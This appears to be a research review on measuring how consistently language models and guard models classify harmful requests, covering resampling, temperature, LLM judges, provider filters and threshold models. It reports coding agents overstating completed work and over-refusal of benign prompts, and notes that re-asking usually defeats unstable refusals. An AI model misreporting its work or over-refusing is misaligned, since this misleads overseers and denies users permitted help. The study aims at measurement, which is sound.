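# Measuring inconsistency and uncertainty when language models classify harmful requests

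## Three reasons a verdict can change

Harmful-request classification means deciding whether a message to an AI system asks for something that a safety policy forbids, such as instructions for a weapon or help with fraud. Language models now do much of this screening. A guard model is trained to label messages as safe or unsafe, and that label is its verdict. A general-purpose chat model can give the same kind of verdict when asked, and it also sorts requests less directly by answering some and refusing others.

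A verdict can change between runs on identical input because a language model computes probabilities for the next piece of text and, under most settings, draws from them at random. The verdict probability is the chance that one run returns "harmful" for a given input and settings. Larsen (2025), in *The Instability of Safety*, measured something close to this for refusals. Larsen sent 876 harmful prompts to four open-weight models of 7 to 12 billion parameters, 20 times each, varying the random seed and the temperature, which controls how random the draw is. Depending on the model, responses to 18% to 28% of the prompts received more than one of the labels refuse, partly comply and comply.

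A flip rate like that doesn't show why the verdicts changed, and the remedy depends on the cause. If the verdict depends on wording, averaging over several wordings may help. If informed people disagree about the request, it needs a clearer policy or a human decision. If the classifier's verdicts don't depend on the request at all, the classifier needs replacing.

### Labels and refusals

A request's label and a model's refusal measure different things, so a study of one is weak evidence about the other. Mishra, Aggarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Separating Prompt Harmfulness from Interaction Safety via Partial Generation*, put 6,000 prompts to seven open-weight models and compared each prompt's original label with a judge's label for the response (a judge is a language model that scores another model's output). The two labels agreed on 50.46% of 41,944 pairs, with a kappa of 0.06, where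 0 means no better than chance. These figures probably overstate the gap, because about five in six of the prompts labelled malicious came from two datasets in which the label marks prompt injection (an attempt to slip instructions past a system), and many injections ask for nothing harmful. The study also found that 509 prompts drew a harmful response from at least one model, but only 18 drew one from all seven. This result is more reliable because it doesn't depend on the prompt labels.

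*LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) examined the internal states of three open models at two points in the input. At the end of the user's instruction, the states grouped by whether the instruction was harmful. After the formatting markers that end the input, they grouped by whether the model went on to refuse. Harmless instructions that a model refused mostly grouped with other harmless instructions at the first point. *HARC* (2026) reports a similar separation in five model families. A model can therefore refuse a request without any internal state that corresponds to a "harmful" verdict.

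A missing refusal is also hard to interpret. *Tool Mediation Alters Refusal Mechanisms in Large Language Models* (2026) does not treat it as proof that the model was willing to comply. The paper counts only responses that explicitly decline on grounds of harm, since a model may also fail to act because it lacks the ability. Refusal studies also need a judge, which is another possible source of flips. Larsen found 154 prompts for which one model, Qwen 2.5 7B, had produced five byte-identical responses at temperature zero, yet the judge gave mixed labels for 9 of those prompts. The intent of a request and the safety of the response can be measured separately. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) uses one judge prompt to score intent (benign, dual-use or malicious) and another to score safety.

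### Inconsistency, uncertainty and guessing

Inconsistency means that the verdict depends on something that should not matter, such as the wording of the request, the order of the answer options, or the other items in the same prompt.

Uncertainty is the lack of a settled answer, and it has two forms. One occurs when a request is contested, meaning that informed people applying the same policy disagree about it. For example, someone who asks how to unlock a dead relative's phone may be an heir or a thief, and two careful reviewers could classify the request differently. The other occurs when the model lacks knowledge, such as when a request uses a trade name for a toxic chemical and the model has no reliable information about the substance. Further facts, definitions or training could remove this second kind of uncertainty, but they would leave most of the first unless the policy changed.

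A classifier is guessing when its verdict does not depend on the content of the request. It may, for example, choose verdicts at random. A classifier that returns "harmful" for every request is also guessing in this sense, although its verdict never changes.

### Three classifiers, one total

Different causes can produce the same count of verdicts, as an invented example shows. A parent asks how to read the messages on a teenage son's phone. Three classifiers each label the request 20 times, 10 times for each of two equivalent wordings, and each returns "harmful" 10 times in total. The experimenter repeats this with a mild version (how to set a daily time limit on the phone) and a severe one (how to read a former partner's messages without her finding out). The table gives the number of "harmful" verdicts for the first and second wordings.

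| Classifier | Mild version | Borderline request | Severe version |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 and 0 | 10 and 0 | 10 and 10 |
| B | 0 and 0 | 5 and 5 | 10 and 10 |
| C | 5 and 5 | 5 and 5 | 5 and 5 |

All three classifiers flag the borderline request as harmful in 10 of 20 runs, and their totals are still equal, at 30 of 60, when the milder and more severe versions are included. Splitting the borderline runs by wording shows that A is inconsistent, because its verdict depends entirely on the phrasing. B and C look identical in that split, but they differ when the runs are split by severity. B never flags the mildest version and always flags the most severe one, so it is uncertain about the borderline request. C flags half the runs at every level of severity, which indicates that it is guessing.

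Real counts vary by chance. A classifier that returns "harmful" with probability one half gives exactly 5 "harmful" verdicts in 10 runs only about a quarter of the time. It would produce A's split, all ten under one wording and none under the other, about once in 524,000 experiments, so chance is not a plausible explanation for that result. Chance could more easily produce a split of 7 and 3. B would show a gap at least that wide in roughly 12% of experiments, so it would take more runs to tell whether the wording affects the verdict.

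The design also does not show why B is uncertain. The request may be contested, or B may lack some piece of knowledge. Repeated verdicts alone cannot distinguish these causes; that requires human labels or a test of whether further information changes the verdict.

Xie and Alanwar (2026), in *Judged in Company*, describe a real case of A's pattern, in which a small model, Qwen3-4B, graded one student's short answer. When the model graded the answer alone, it gave "correct" a probability of 0.97. When it graded the answer in a batch with 24 others, it gave "partial" a probability of 1.00. In a second batch it gave "partial" 0.85, and in a third it gave "correct" 1.00. Rerunning any one of these prompts would have made the verdict look fairly settled.

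### Disturbances near the threshold

The causes also combine. Suppose a classifier gives each request an unobserved (latent) harm score and returns "harmful" whenever the score exceeds a decision threshold of 5. Suppose also that the mild version scores 2, the borderline request 5 and the severe version 8, and that one wording adds half a point while the other subtracts half a point. These values produce A's row of the table. The wording shifts all three scores by the same amount, but only the borderline request is close enough to the threshold for its verdict to change. A's flip therefore requires both a disturbance and a request near the threshold.

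Studies of other tasks support this. *Small Edits, Shifting Decisions* (2026) tested six models on French inputs with small alterations. In every model, answers flipped most often on the quarter of items with the narrowest margin between the top two answers. *When Irrelevant Text Matters* (2026) found the same pattern when irrelevant text accompanied a question to a multimodal model. The pattern is similar when different judges assess the same response. In *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (2026), two judges of responses to HarmBench, a set of harmful requests, gave opposite verdicts in 4% of cases, while in 21% only one of them chose the middle category, "ambiguous".

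When a score is near the threshold, a small change can flip the verdict. Xie and Alanwar calculate that, if scores follow a normal distribution and the threshold is the median, a change of context that accounts for 1% of the variance in scores flips 4.5% of decisions, and one that accounts for 10% flips 14.4%. A developer who inspects only average scores could easily miss these flips.

Some flips do fall on clear cases, though. In *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?*, Weng, Feng and Xie (2026) gave safety judges a written policy and records of AI agents' actions, then reworded the policy in ways that three human annotators had certified as equivalent. Depending on the judge, 18% to 43% of all the flips they observed came from these rewordings and fell on cases that were clear to human labellers. Weng and colleagues call this range an upper bound because one rewording moved the policy's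 exceptions to the front, which may have changed which rule stood out. Without that rewording, the range is 15.1% to 34.4%. However, half the cases in their main sample were ambiguous, compared with only about 10% in the benchmark they drew on, so the share of flips on clear cases would presumably be larger in the benchmark's natural mix. A case can also be clear to people and still lie near a particular judge's threshold, so the threshold account can explain some of these flips, but only if the judge scored those cases wrongly.

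### Steady verdicts that are uncertain or wrong

A model can give stable verdicts and still be uncertain. One reason is that a model set to always pick its most probable label will give the same verdict in every run, even if it assigns that label a probability of 51% and the alternative 49%. Bartsch, Jorgensen and Rosati (2023), in *Self-Consistency of Large Language Models under Ambiguity*, gave OpenAI models number sequences with more than one valid continuation. Average consistency across contexts ranged from 67% to 82%, yet the models usually placed significant probability on the alternative answers.

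A model can also be consistently wrong. In *The Alignment Paradox* (2026), a study of factual questions, more than 68% of one class of confident errors persisted through ten resamplings. Among answers with a probability of at least 0.95, agreement between samples barely distinguished right from wrong (AUROC was 0.535 for one model and 0.516 for another, where 0.5 is chance). This is a hard test because it includes only confident answers. Over a wider range, *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) found a positive correlation between self-consistency and correctness in all twelve combinations it examined, though none was above 0.6. Some apparently consistent errors are scoring artefacts. *When Agents Disagree With Themselves* (2026) lists 61 cases in which a model answered a hard question consistently. The scoring rule marked 52 of them wrong, but about 30% of those 52 were correct answers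 in a form the rule did not accept.

None of these three studies concerns harm labels, but the same logic applies. A classifier that has learned a mistaken rule about security research, for example, will apply that rule each time it classifies the same request.

### Is inconsistency a measure of uncertainty?

Researchers disagree about whether to distinguish inconsistency from uncertainty. One common approach measures uncertainty by how much a model's answers change between samples. *Systematic Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation Methods in Large Language Models* (2025), for example, describes a model that frequently changes its answer as uncertain. Semantic entropy also takes this approach. Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar introduced it for language models in 2023, and Farquhar and colleagues used it in 2024 to detect hallucinations, false statements that a model presents as fact. According to *Measuring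 Free-Form Decision-Making Inconsistency of Language Models in Military Crisis Simulations* (2024), the underlying idea is that more inconsistency indicates less confidence. *Estimating LLM Consistency* (2025) outlines the procedure, which is to sample several answers, group those with the same meaning and compute the entropy of the groups. The entropy is zero when all answers agree and largest when they spread evenly across the groups. With only two possible verdicts, the grouping is trivial and the entropy depends only on the verdict probability.

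Huang, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Unlocking the Power of LLM Uncertainty for Active In-Context Example Selection*, deliberately provoke inconsistency. Their method, Unc-TTP, asks a model to classify a text three times: with no hint, with the correct label as a hint and with a wrong label as a hint. Scoring each answer right or wrong gives eight possible patterns. Three right or three wrong answers count as certain, and the other six patterns as uncertain. On sarcasm, humour and financial sentiment, using the "uncertain" texts as worked examples in a prompt raised average accuracy for three models by 1.2 to 3.7 percentage points over the previous best selection method.

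This usage is convenient because it needs no access to a model's internal probabilities, so it works on commercial systems. It also often predicts errors. In *How Language Models Fail* (2026), agreement between answers predicted failures on reasoning tasks much better than uncertainty within a single answer did. However, it does not show why answers agree or vary. Unc-TTP classifies a consistently wrong model as certain, and it cannot distinguish a model that lacks an answer from one that defers to any hint. *Variability Need Not Imply Error* (2024) points out that several different answers can all be adequate, and for a contested request both verdicts may be defensible. In the invented example, entropy over all 20 borderline runs is identical for A, B and C. Entropy within one wording is zero for A, so A appears certain.

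Other researchers treat inconsistency and uncertainty as separate quantities. Scherrer, Shi and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating the Moral Beliefs Encoded in LLMs*, presented 28 models with 1,367 moral scenarios, each in six equivalent question forms, and sampled every form repeatedly. Their two measures correspond to the two parts of an identity:

$$H(\bar p) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{z} H(p_z) + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{z} KL(p_z \,\|\, \bar p)$$

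Here *p<sub>z</sub>* is the distribution of answers under question form *z*, *p̄* is the average over the *n* forms, *H* is entropy and *KL* measures how far one distribution is from another. The first term measures uncertainty within a form, and the second measures disagreement between forms. All three classifiers have a total of 1 bit on the borderline request. A's total comes entirely from disagreement between forms, while the totals for B and C come entirely from uncertainty within a form.

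The separation identifies A but does not distinguish B from C. In Scherrer and colleagues' plot, a model that chooses at random also appears among the consistent but uncertain models. Their easy scenarios, where one action was plainly better, serve the same purpose as the mild and severe versions in the example. On these, some of OpenAI's smallest models were certain within each form but inconsistent between forms, partly because the order of the options affected their answers. Small models from Google and BigScience were consistent but uncertain even in these scenarios, which is closer to guessing.

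*Not Self-Decidable* (2026), which concerns what an automatic verifier of AI agents can check, rejects the view that flips on borderline cases are appropriate humility. Models agreed almost perfectly on clear cases but gave confident, opposite answers on borderline ones, each leaning its own way. The paper argues that a model that changes its label under a paraphrase is not tracking a property of the case. This seems too strong. The rubric forbade hedging, so the models had to give definite answers, and two models with different thresholds would also contradict each other on exactly these borderline cases. A classifier that tracks harm imperfectly will flip under paraphrase near its threshold and hold steady elsewhere, as A does.

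Measuring these quantities separately takes more work. Scherrer and colleagues collected up to 60 answers per scenario from each model, and they noted that a different choice of question forms can lead to different conclusions. Researchers also have to subtract the ordinary variation between reruns. For one judge, GPT-5.4-mini, Weng and colleagues found that 7% to 9% of verdicts flipped under each equivalent rewording, but identical reruns disagreed 6.8% of the time, which left an excess of about 1 percentage point. Finally, someone has to check that the wordings are equivalent, because if a paraphrase changes the request, a model that responds to the change will look inconsistent.

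## Repeated sampling of the same request

The most direct way to estimate a verdict probability is to send the same request many times and count the verdicts. A repeat is another run with the same settings and the identical input, which includes much more than the text of the request.

### What to fix and what to record

Providers sometimes update a model without changing its name, so an experimenter should request a dated version and record the version the server reports. In *Behind Aggregate Scores*, Yorke (2026) reran a judge that compares two models' answers to Arena-Hard benchmark prompts. The main runs all used one dated version of GPT-4.1 on a single day. An earlier comparison used an undated name in May and again in August, so a change of model may explain some of the disagreement between the two runs.

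With open-weight models, results also depend on the hosting company. Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, tested whether coding agents overstate the work they have done. They ran DeepSeek-V4-Flash 50 times through each of two hosts, and its reports missed 61% of the planted defects on one host and 42% on the other.

The input includes the system prompt (standing instructions that precede the user's message), the template that marks conversation turns and, for a judge, the rubric. If a run changes any of these, it is a test for inconsistency rather than a repeat.

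The sampling settings include the temperature, the seed, the limit on output length and any rule that discards unlikely tokens before the draw. A token is the word or part of a word that a model produces at each step. One such rule, top-p, keeps the most probable tokens until their probabilities reach a chosen total and drops the rest. With a total of 0.9, a verdict token with probability 0.05 can never appear if the alternative has 0.95. The seed should vary between repeats while everything else stays fixed, because reusing a seed tends to reproduce the same draw and makes an uncertain model look certain. Smyth and colleagues used coding tools that had no seed setting, so they ran each condition 20 times and reported the distribution.

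A parser, the program that turns the model's text into a label, can also introduce errors. Larsen's parser takes the first occurrence of "refuse", "partial" or "comply" in the judge's output, so an output that began by explaining why "refuse" did not apply would still be labelled "refuse". In one pilot in *Pinned and Still Unstable* (Ayyagari, 2026), about 24% of the outputs from a Gemini 2.5 Pro judge contained no readable verdict because the text hit the length limit first. Ayyagari attributes this to repetitive text caused by a deliberately small reasoning budget, and a required output format removed almost all the failures. Unreadable outputs should be counted as a separate outcome, because dropping them may remove the harder cases and scoring them as "safe" records a verdict the judge never gave.

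If a judge labels the responses, the experimenter should also record the judge's version, rubric and temperature, and store every response so that the judge can label it again. Disagreement between labels for the same stored response must come from the judge, and any further disagreement between responses to the same request comes from the model.

Finally, a provider may return a stored answer instead of running the model again. Ayyagari did nothing to prevent this and therefore treats the measured flip rates as lower bounds. Adding a different meaningless string to each request would prevent the reuse of stored answers, but the inputs would no longer be strictly identical.

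### Filter blocks and model-written refusals

A refusal can come from the model or from a separate filter that the provider runs. Jordan (2026), in *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models*, measured the two separately while screening prompts for a study of persuasion. Jordan sent 7,664 prompts from ten public benchmarks once to each of six commercial models, and used the status codes returned with each response to tell filter blocks from refusals that the model wrote.

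For Claude Opus 5, the filter stopped 794 prompts and the model refused 790, so half of its apparent refusals came from the filter. Of the blocked prompts, 517 came from sets that their creators had labelled benign. Filters blocked 146 prompts for GPT-5.6 Sol, 38 and 19 for two Gemini models, and none for Claude Haiku 4.5 or GPT-5 mini. On OR-Bench-Hard, a set of harmless prompts that look harmful, the filter blocked 17.4% of prompts sent to Opus 5 and the model refused another 6.2%. Counting both as model refusals would give a rate of 23.6%, almost four times the model's own.

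Repeated runs mix refusals by the filter with refusals by the model unless the experimenter records which one acted. If the filter blocks a request with probability *b*, and the model refuses a fraction *r* of the runs that get through, the overall refusal probability is *b* + (1 − *b*)*r*. When *b* is 0.3 and *r* is 0.4, this is 58%, but many other combinations of *b* and *r* give the same result.

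The measured refusal rate also depends on how refusals are detected. A common shortcut is to search for an opening phrase such as "I'm sorry". On Jordan's prompts, this method gave GPT-5 mini a refusal rate of 32.8%, compared with 20.9% when two judge models had to agree, because GPT-5 mini often opens with a refusal phrase and then answers. The shortcut undercounted refusals by Opus 5 (7.0% against 11.5%), which refuses in more conversational language. The judges also made mistakes. On a sample of 89 responses weighted towards difficult cases, one human annotator disagreed with their joint label on eight, and in seven of those the judges had called a compliant response a refusal.

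Jordan then ran each refused prompt from outside the harmful sets four more times. Depending on the model, between 1.9% and 15.0% of these prompts received both refusals and answers. These figures are rough because they exclude responses the judges disagreed about. Those responses were mostly borderline, so excluding them removes the prompts most likely to vary. For GPT-5.6 Sol, the share ranged from 1.1% to 29.1% depending on how the disputed responses were counted.

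### Temperature zero

Many evaluators set the temperature to zero to make results reproducible. This can hide uncertainty, as the arithmetic of a choice between two verdict tokens shows. If the model's raw score for "harmful" exceeds its score for "harmless" by *z*, then at temperature *T* the probability of "harmful" is

$$p_T = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z/T}}$$

If the scores of two verdict tokens differ by 1.39, the higher-scoring token has a probability of 0.80 at temperature 1 and 0.99 at temperature 0.3. At temperature zero, the model always returns the higher-scoring token, however small the difference. Ten identical verdicts at temperature zero therefore show which verdict scores higher, but not by how much. A verdict probability measured at one temperature also can't be used as the probability at another.

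Outputs can still vary at temperature zero because computers round after each addition, so the order of the additions can change the total. In standard double-precision arithmetic, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) gives 0.6. A server that processes many requests together may add the same numbers in a different order on each run. If two tokens are almost tied, the difference can change which one the model picks, and that choice affects all the text that follows. Ayyagari lists two other possible causes. Some models send each token to a few specialised sub-networks, and the routing may depend on what other users have sent. Providers may also move requests between types of hardware. Ayyagari takes these explanations from earlier work and did not test them.

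In Larsen's tests at temperature zero, Llama 3.1 8B gave byte-identical responses under all five seeds for 73.4% of prompts, but Qwen 2.5 7B did so for only 17.6%. The seed doesn't affect which tokens are chosen at this temperature, so something in the computation must have varied. Larsen thinks rounding is the likely cause but did not rerun the models under strictly deterministic settings.

Flips at temperature zero are a poor substitute for random sampling because they occur only where two tokens are nearly tied, and their frequency depends on the server as well as the model. A few flips suggest a near-tie somewhere in the text, but they don't give the probability of the verdict.

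### What repeats estimate

Suppose a classifier answers with a single token at temperature 1, with no rule that discards unlikely tokens. Each repeat is then an independent draw that returns "harmful" with probability *p*, the probability the model assigns to that token. If several tokens stand for the same verdict, such as "harmful" with and without a capital letter, *p* is the sum of their probabilities. Counting verdicts only estimates *p* and doesn't measure any other kind of uncertainty. If the provider reveals token probabilities, one call gives *p* almost exactly, whereas 100 repeats would estimate it with a standard error of about 5 percentage points when *p* is near one half. Repeats are still useful when the provider hides the probabilities.

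This changes if the model reasons before it gives a verdict. The verdict probability is then an average over all the reasoning texts *r* that the model might write:

$$p = \sum_r P(r)\, q_r$$

Here *q<sub>r</sub>* is the probability of "harmful" once the model has written *r*. If 60% of the possible texts lead to "harmful" with probability 0.99 and the other 40% lead to it with probability 0.01, the verdict looks almost certain in any single run, even though *p* is about 0.60. This means *p* can be estimated from repeated runs but not from the token probability in a single run. Where *q<sub>r</sub>* is available, averaging it over the runs is at least as precise as counting verdicts, although the gain would be negligible in this example. The same reasoning applies to refusals, because the label depends on the whole response rather than one token.

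Temperature zero is a less reliable way to find a model's most common verdict when the model reasons before answering. The model picks the most probable token at each step and so follows one line of reasoning, which may end in the less common verdict.

Yorke's reruns at temperature zero are consistent with this. An unchanged rerun altered the outcome on 17.7% to 21.2% of prompts when the judge reasoned first, depending on the instructions, and on 2.0% to 7.0% when it gave only a label. A plausible explanation is that a longer text gives small rounding differences more chances to change a token. Under the default instructions, the label-only version also dropped the requests to write a reference answer and look for errors, which may have contributed to the difference. But the fall was just as steep, from 19.3% to 2.0%, under criteria that never asked for a reference answer. The label-only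 judge was more stable partly because it called many more ties (43.5% of prompts under the default criteria, up from 18.5%).

### How many runs

If a classifier labels a request "harmful" with probability *p* on each independent run, two runs disagree with probability 2*p*(1 − *p*), since either run could be the one that returns "harmful". That is 50% when *p* is one half and 18% when *p* is 0.1. Two matching verdicts are therefore weak evidence that the classifier is consistent on that request, since verdicts chosen by coin flip also match half the time.

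For more than two runs, the Wilson interval gives a range of plausible values for *p*. If a share *p̂* of *n* runs returned "harmful", the 95% interval is

$$\frac{\hat p + \dfrac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\dfrac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n} + \dfrac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \dfrac{z^2}{n}}, \qquad z = 1.96$$

This *z* is a constant from the normal distribution, unrelated to the score difference above. Six "harmful" verdicts in ten runs give an interval of about 31% to 83%, so the model may still label the request harmless more often than not. A simpler textbook formula adds and subtracts 1.96 standard errors, but it fails when every run gives the same verdict, because the estimated error is then zero and the interval shrinks to a point. The Wilson interval stays wide even then.

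A small number of runs can also miss a minority verdict. If that verdict has a probability of 10%, the chance that five runs all miss it is 0.9<sup>5</sup>, or 59%. It takes 29 runs to have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once.

| Runs | 95% interval if 60% are "harmful" | Chance of missing a 10% minority verdict | Upper 95% limit on the minority verdict if all runs agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 23% to 88% | 59% | 43% |
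| 10 | 31% to 83% | 35% | 28% |
| 20 | 39% to 78% | 12% | 16% |
| 50 | 46% to 72% | 0.5% | 7% |

The last column matters most for safety work. Five identical verdicts can't rule out a minority verdict that occurs 40% of the time. These figures assume that runs are independent and that the probability of each verdict stays constant. Repeats that depend on one another provide less information.

### Refusals under different seeds and temperatures

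Larsen's refusal study is a large application of the design to safety behaviour. It ran each prompt 20 times, using five seeds at each of four temperatures (0, 0.3, 0.7 and 1). Only runs at the same temperature are strict repeats, because verdict probabilities change with temperature.

Larsen summarises each prompt with a Safety Stability Index (SSI), the share of runs that received the most common of the three labels. Twenty identical labels give an SSI of 1, and a prompt with an SSI below 0.8 counts as unstable. With one unified judge, mean SSI ranged from 0.938 for the two Qwen models to 0.965 for Gemma 3 12B, and between 6.7% and 12.0% of prompts were unstable, depending on the model. The index depends on the number of runs, so studies with different numbers of runs are hard to compare. A classifier that picks between two labels at random has an expected SSI of about 0.69 over five runs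 and 0.59 over twenty, because small samples are more likely to be lopsided by chance.

Comparing seeds at a fixed temperature is closer to a true repeat. The average flip rate, here the share of prompts with more than one label across the five seeds, rose from 7.8% at temperature 0 to 19.4% at temperature 1. Both figures would probably be higher with more seeds, since five runs often miss a minority label. These figures come from the current version of the paper, which names AdvBench and HarmBench as the sources of the prompts. The first version gave 9.5% and 19.6% and named BeaverTails as the source.

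The most unstable prompts were mainly requests for copyrighted text, such as song lyrics or passages from books. One of these drew 2 refusals, 11 partial answers and 7 full answers. An obvious compromise on such requests is to supply a short extract with a disclaimer, and giving these partial answers their own label raises the flip rate. Averaged over the four models, Larsen's flip rate was 24.9% with three labels, 17.8% with partial answers counted as full answers, and 11.4% with partial answers counted as refusals. The last scoring rule is reasonable and removes more than half of the flips, so benchmarks should report which rule they used along with the flip rate.

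A single run of Llama 3.1 8B, the only model in this part of the study, matched the majority label of all 20 runs 92.5% of the time, and the majority of three runs matched it 95.1% of the time. When Larsen compared single runs with the majority of the five seeds at the same temperature, agreement was 98.7% at temperature zero and 90.3% at temperature 1. The majority label, which the paper calls "ground truth", is only the model's most common label, so the high agreement at temperature zero shows only that the output repeats. The majority also includes the run being tested, which raises the agreement slightly.

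Some of the flips came from the judge, Claude 3.5 Haiku. It gave mixed labels to byte-identical responses on 9 Qwen 2.5 prompts, which make up 11% of that model's 81 flips at temperature zero. Llama had only one such prompt out of 643. The judge's share of Qwen 2.5's flips could be much higher. If the judge were as inconsistent on all 876 prompts as on the 154 with identical responses, it would give mixed labels to about 51 of them even if the model's responses never changed. This extrapolation is crude, because responses that are identical all five times may be unusual. The judge ran at its default temperature of 1, which probably added to the noise.

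Larsen also recomputed the flip rate for Llama and Qwen 2.5 using only responses that two judges had labelled the same way, and it fell from 26.8% to 17.5%. Judges tend to disagree about borderline responses, so this filter also removes real variation in the models' behaviour. As Larsen points out, the drop is therefore not an estimate of judge noise.

When a model's refusals are unstable, an attacker can simply keep asking. In Larsen's runs, 454 combinations of prompt and model produced at least one compliant response, and the median expected number of attempts needed to get one was two. So for at least half of these combinations, the model complied in about half the runs or more.

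### Repeated verdicts from judges

Three studies of judges report figures that seem far apart. In a pilot by Ayyagari, a Gemini 2.5 Pro judge at temperature zero had a mean flip rate of 6.4%. Yorke found that rerunning the default Arena-Hard setup changed the outcome on 21.2% of prompts. Smyth and colleagues had a judge label 774 agent runs eight times each, and 91.1% of the runs got the same label every time. None of the judges was classifying harm, so the figures can't be carried over to harmful requests, but they show what affects a flip rate.

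Much of the apparent spread between studies comes from the choice of metric. Ayyagari's 6.4% is the average share of pairs of runs that disagree, while the share of items with an unstable verdict was 20% (10 of 50). The judge gave the same verdict in every run on the other 40 items, and about a third of pairs disagreed on the unstable ones. The table gives both measures for the studies and for Larsen's refusals at temperature zero. Its ranges and approximate figure are calculated from the published averages.

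| Study | What the judge decided | Runs | Items with more than one verdict | Pairs of runs that disagree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Larsen, temperature zero | Whether a response refused, partly complied or complied | 5 | 7.8% | about 4% |
| Ayyagari, pilot | Which of two answers was better | 10 | 20% | 6.4% |
| Yorke, default setup | Which of two answers was better, in both orders | 3 | 21% to 32% | 21.2% |
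| Smyth and colleagues | How an agent reported unfinished work | 8 | 8.9% | 3% to 4% |

The share of items with more than one verdict can only grow as runs are added, so it is comparable only between studies with the same number of runs. The expected share of pairs of runs that disagree does not depend on the number of runs. For an item with two possible verdicts, it is 2*p*(1 − *p*), where *p* is the probability of one of the verdicts. On this measure, three of the four studies have similar results, and only Yorke's differs noticeably.

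The task explains at least part of the remaining gap. Yorke's two models were almost evenly matched (one scored about 53 out of 100 overall), so many prompts were close to the boundary between a win and a loss. A rerun changed the outcome 43.4% of the time when the judge's scores for the two answers were tied, but only about 5% of the time at the two widest margins. Ayyagari's pilot compared two models of different capability, which should produce fewer close results. Each outcome in Yorke's study also combines two calls to the judge, one for each order of the answers, and a change in either can alter the result. Averaging the two calls can turn a tie in one order and a slight preference in the other into a win. Counting those cases as ties reduces the 21.2% only to 19.3%, so this scoring rule explains little.

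The judge of agents' reports had an easier task. It received a list of the files that the agent had not opened and decided whether the report admitted the gap, left it out or falsely claimed a complete review. A single label matched the majority of the eight labels 97.7% of the time. In 43 of the 69 cases with mixed labels, the split was between leaving the gap out and making a false claim, where a report's wording can be ambiguous.

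The rate of disagreement also depends on the judge. Ayyagari's full experiment compared ten models with a fixed baseline on 500 Arena-Hard prompts. The share of disagreeing pairs was 0.13% for Claude Haiku 4.5, 4.94% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 5.16% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, although all three ran on the same platform at temperature zero. The judges differed mainly in how many items they judged inconsistently. On those items, between 34% and 40% of pairs disagreed for each judge.

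Average scores hide most of this variation. The three runs of Yorke's default setup gave overall scores of 52.82, 54.02 and 53.50. Between the first two, 105 prompts changed outcome, but 56 moved towards one model and 49 towards the other, so the changes nearly cancelled out. Ayyagari likewise found that rerunning the Gemini judge never changed which models made up the top one, three or five. Uncertainty in the ranking came mainly from the limited number of prompts, so more reruns would do little to reduce it. This cancelling does not help a harm classifier that decides whether to block a particular message, because each user receives a single verdict.

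## Threshold models of the harmful-or-not decision

Repeated runs can show that a classifier labels a request "harmful" 60% of the time, but not why. Threshold models offer one explanation. They keep the latent harm score and decision threshold described earlier, and add random variation between runs. Psychologists developed these models to study how people detect faint sights and sounds, and several researchers have now fitted them to language models.

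### The basic model

Let *h* be the latent harm score of a request and *t* the decision threshold. On each run the classifier adds a random error to *h*, drawn from a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation *s*. The verdict is "harmful" if the total exceeds *t*, which happens when the error exceeds *t* − *h*. Because the normal distribution is symmetric, the probability is

$$P(\text{harmful}) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{h-t}{s}\right)$$

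Here Φ(*x*) is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below *x*. If the noise is 1, a request 0.25 above the threshold has a verdict probability of Φ(0.25), or about 60%. The probability is the same if the noise is 2 and the request is 0.5 above the threshold. The verdict probability alone therefore doesn't show how noisy the classifier is or how close the request is to the threshold.

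Doubling every score, threshold and standard deviation in a threshold model leaves all the probabilities unchanged, so testing more requests can't determine the scale. Researchers usually set the noise's standard deviation to 1, a choice that *The interpretation of behavior-model correlations in unidentified cognitive models* describes as essentially arbitrary. Each language model's distances from the threshold are then in units of its own noise, so they can't show which of two language models rates a request as more harmful.

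A classifier that answers with one token fits this model closely. In the earlier formula for its verdict probability, the difference between the two tokens' raw scores corresponds to *h* − *t*, and the temperature corresponds to the noise. The formula uses a logistic curve instead of a normal one, but the two are very similar.

### A threshold that varies

The threshold may vary as well. A model that reasons before answering could read the policy strictly in one run and leniently in the next, which changes the cutoff rather than the estimate of harm. If the evidence has noise *s<sub>e</sub>*, and the threshold varies independently around an average *t̄* with noise *s<sub>t</sub>*, the variances add:

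$$P(\text{harmful}) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{h-\bar t}{\sqrt{s_e^2+s_t^2}}\right)$$

A classifier with evidence noise of 0.6 and threshold noise of 0.8 has a combined noise of 1, so on every request it has the same verdict probability as a classifier with evidence noise of 1 and a fixed threshold. More binary verdicts on single requests would measure the combined noise more precisely but could not show how much of it came from each source. The difference matters to a developer because applying a fixed cutoff to a numerical score would remove only the threshold noise.

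Standard signal detection theory assumes that the threshold does not vary. Benjamin, Diaz and Wee (2009) challenge this assumption in *Signal detection with criterion noise*, calling it tacit but fundamental. Mueller and Weidemann (2008) use noise in the decision to explain observed violations of the theory in *Decision noise*, and say that researchers rarely test even its basic assumptions.

### Separating the two kinds of noise

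A classifier needs no threshold if it is asked which of two requests is more harmful and picks the one with the higher score. *Dissociating sensory, decisional, and metacognitive noise in perceptual decision making*, a study of people judging numbers of dots, uses such comparisons to put an upper bound on sensory noise. Suppose two requests lie one unit of combined noise apart. Both scores carry an error, so the noise in their difference is √2 times the evidence noise. The classifier then picks the more harmful request 76% of the time if the evidence noise is 1, and 88% of the time if it is 0.6. This assumes that a request gets the same score in a pair as alone. Each pair should also appear in both orders, in case the model tends to pick the first option.

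Repeating runs under several conditions helps when the experimenter knows what moves the threshold. In the invented example below, a classifier with noise of 1 runs many times on three requests under each of two system prompts, which set the threshold at 4.5 and 5.5.

| Harm score | "Harmful" with threshold 4.5 | "Harmful" with threshold 5.5 | Both prompts pooled |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 31% | 7% | 19% |
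| 5 | 69% | 31% | 50% |
| 6 | 93% | 69% | 81% |

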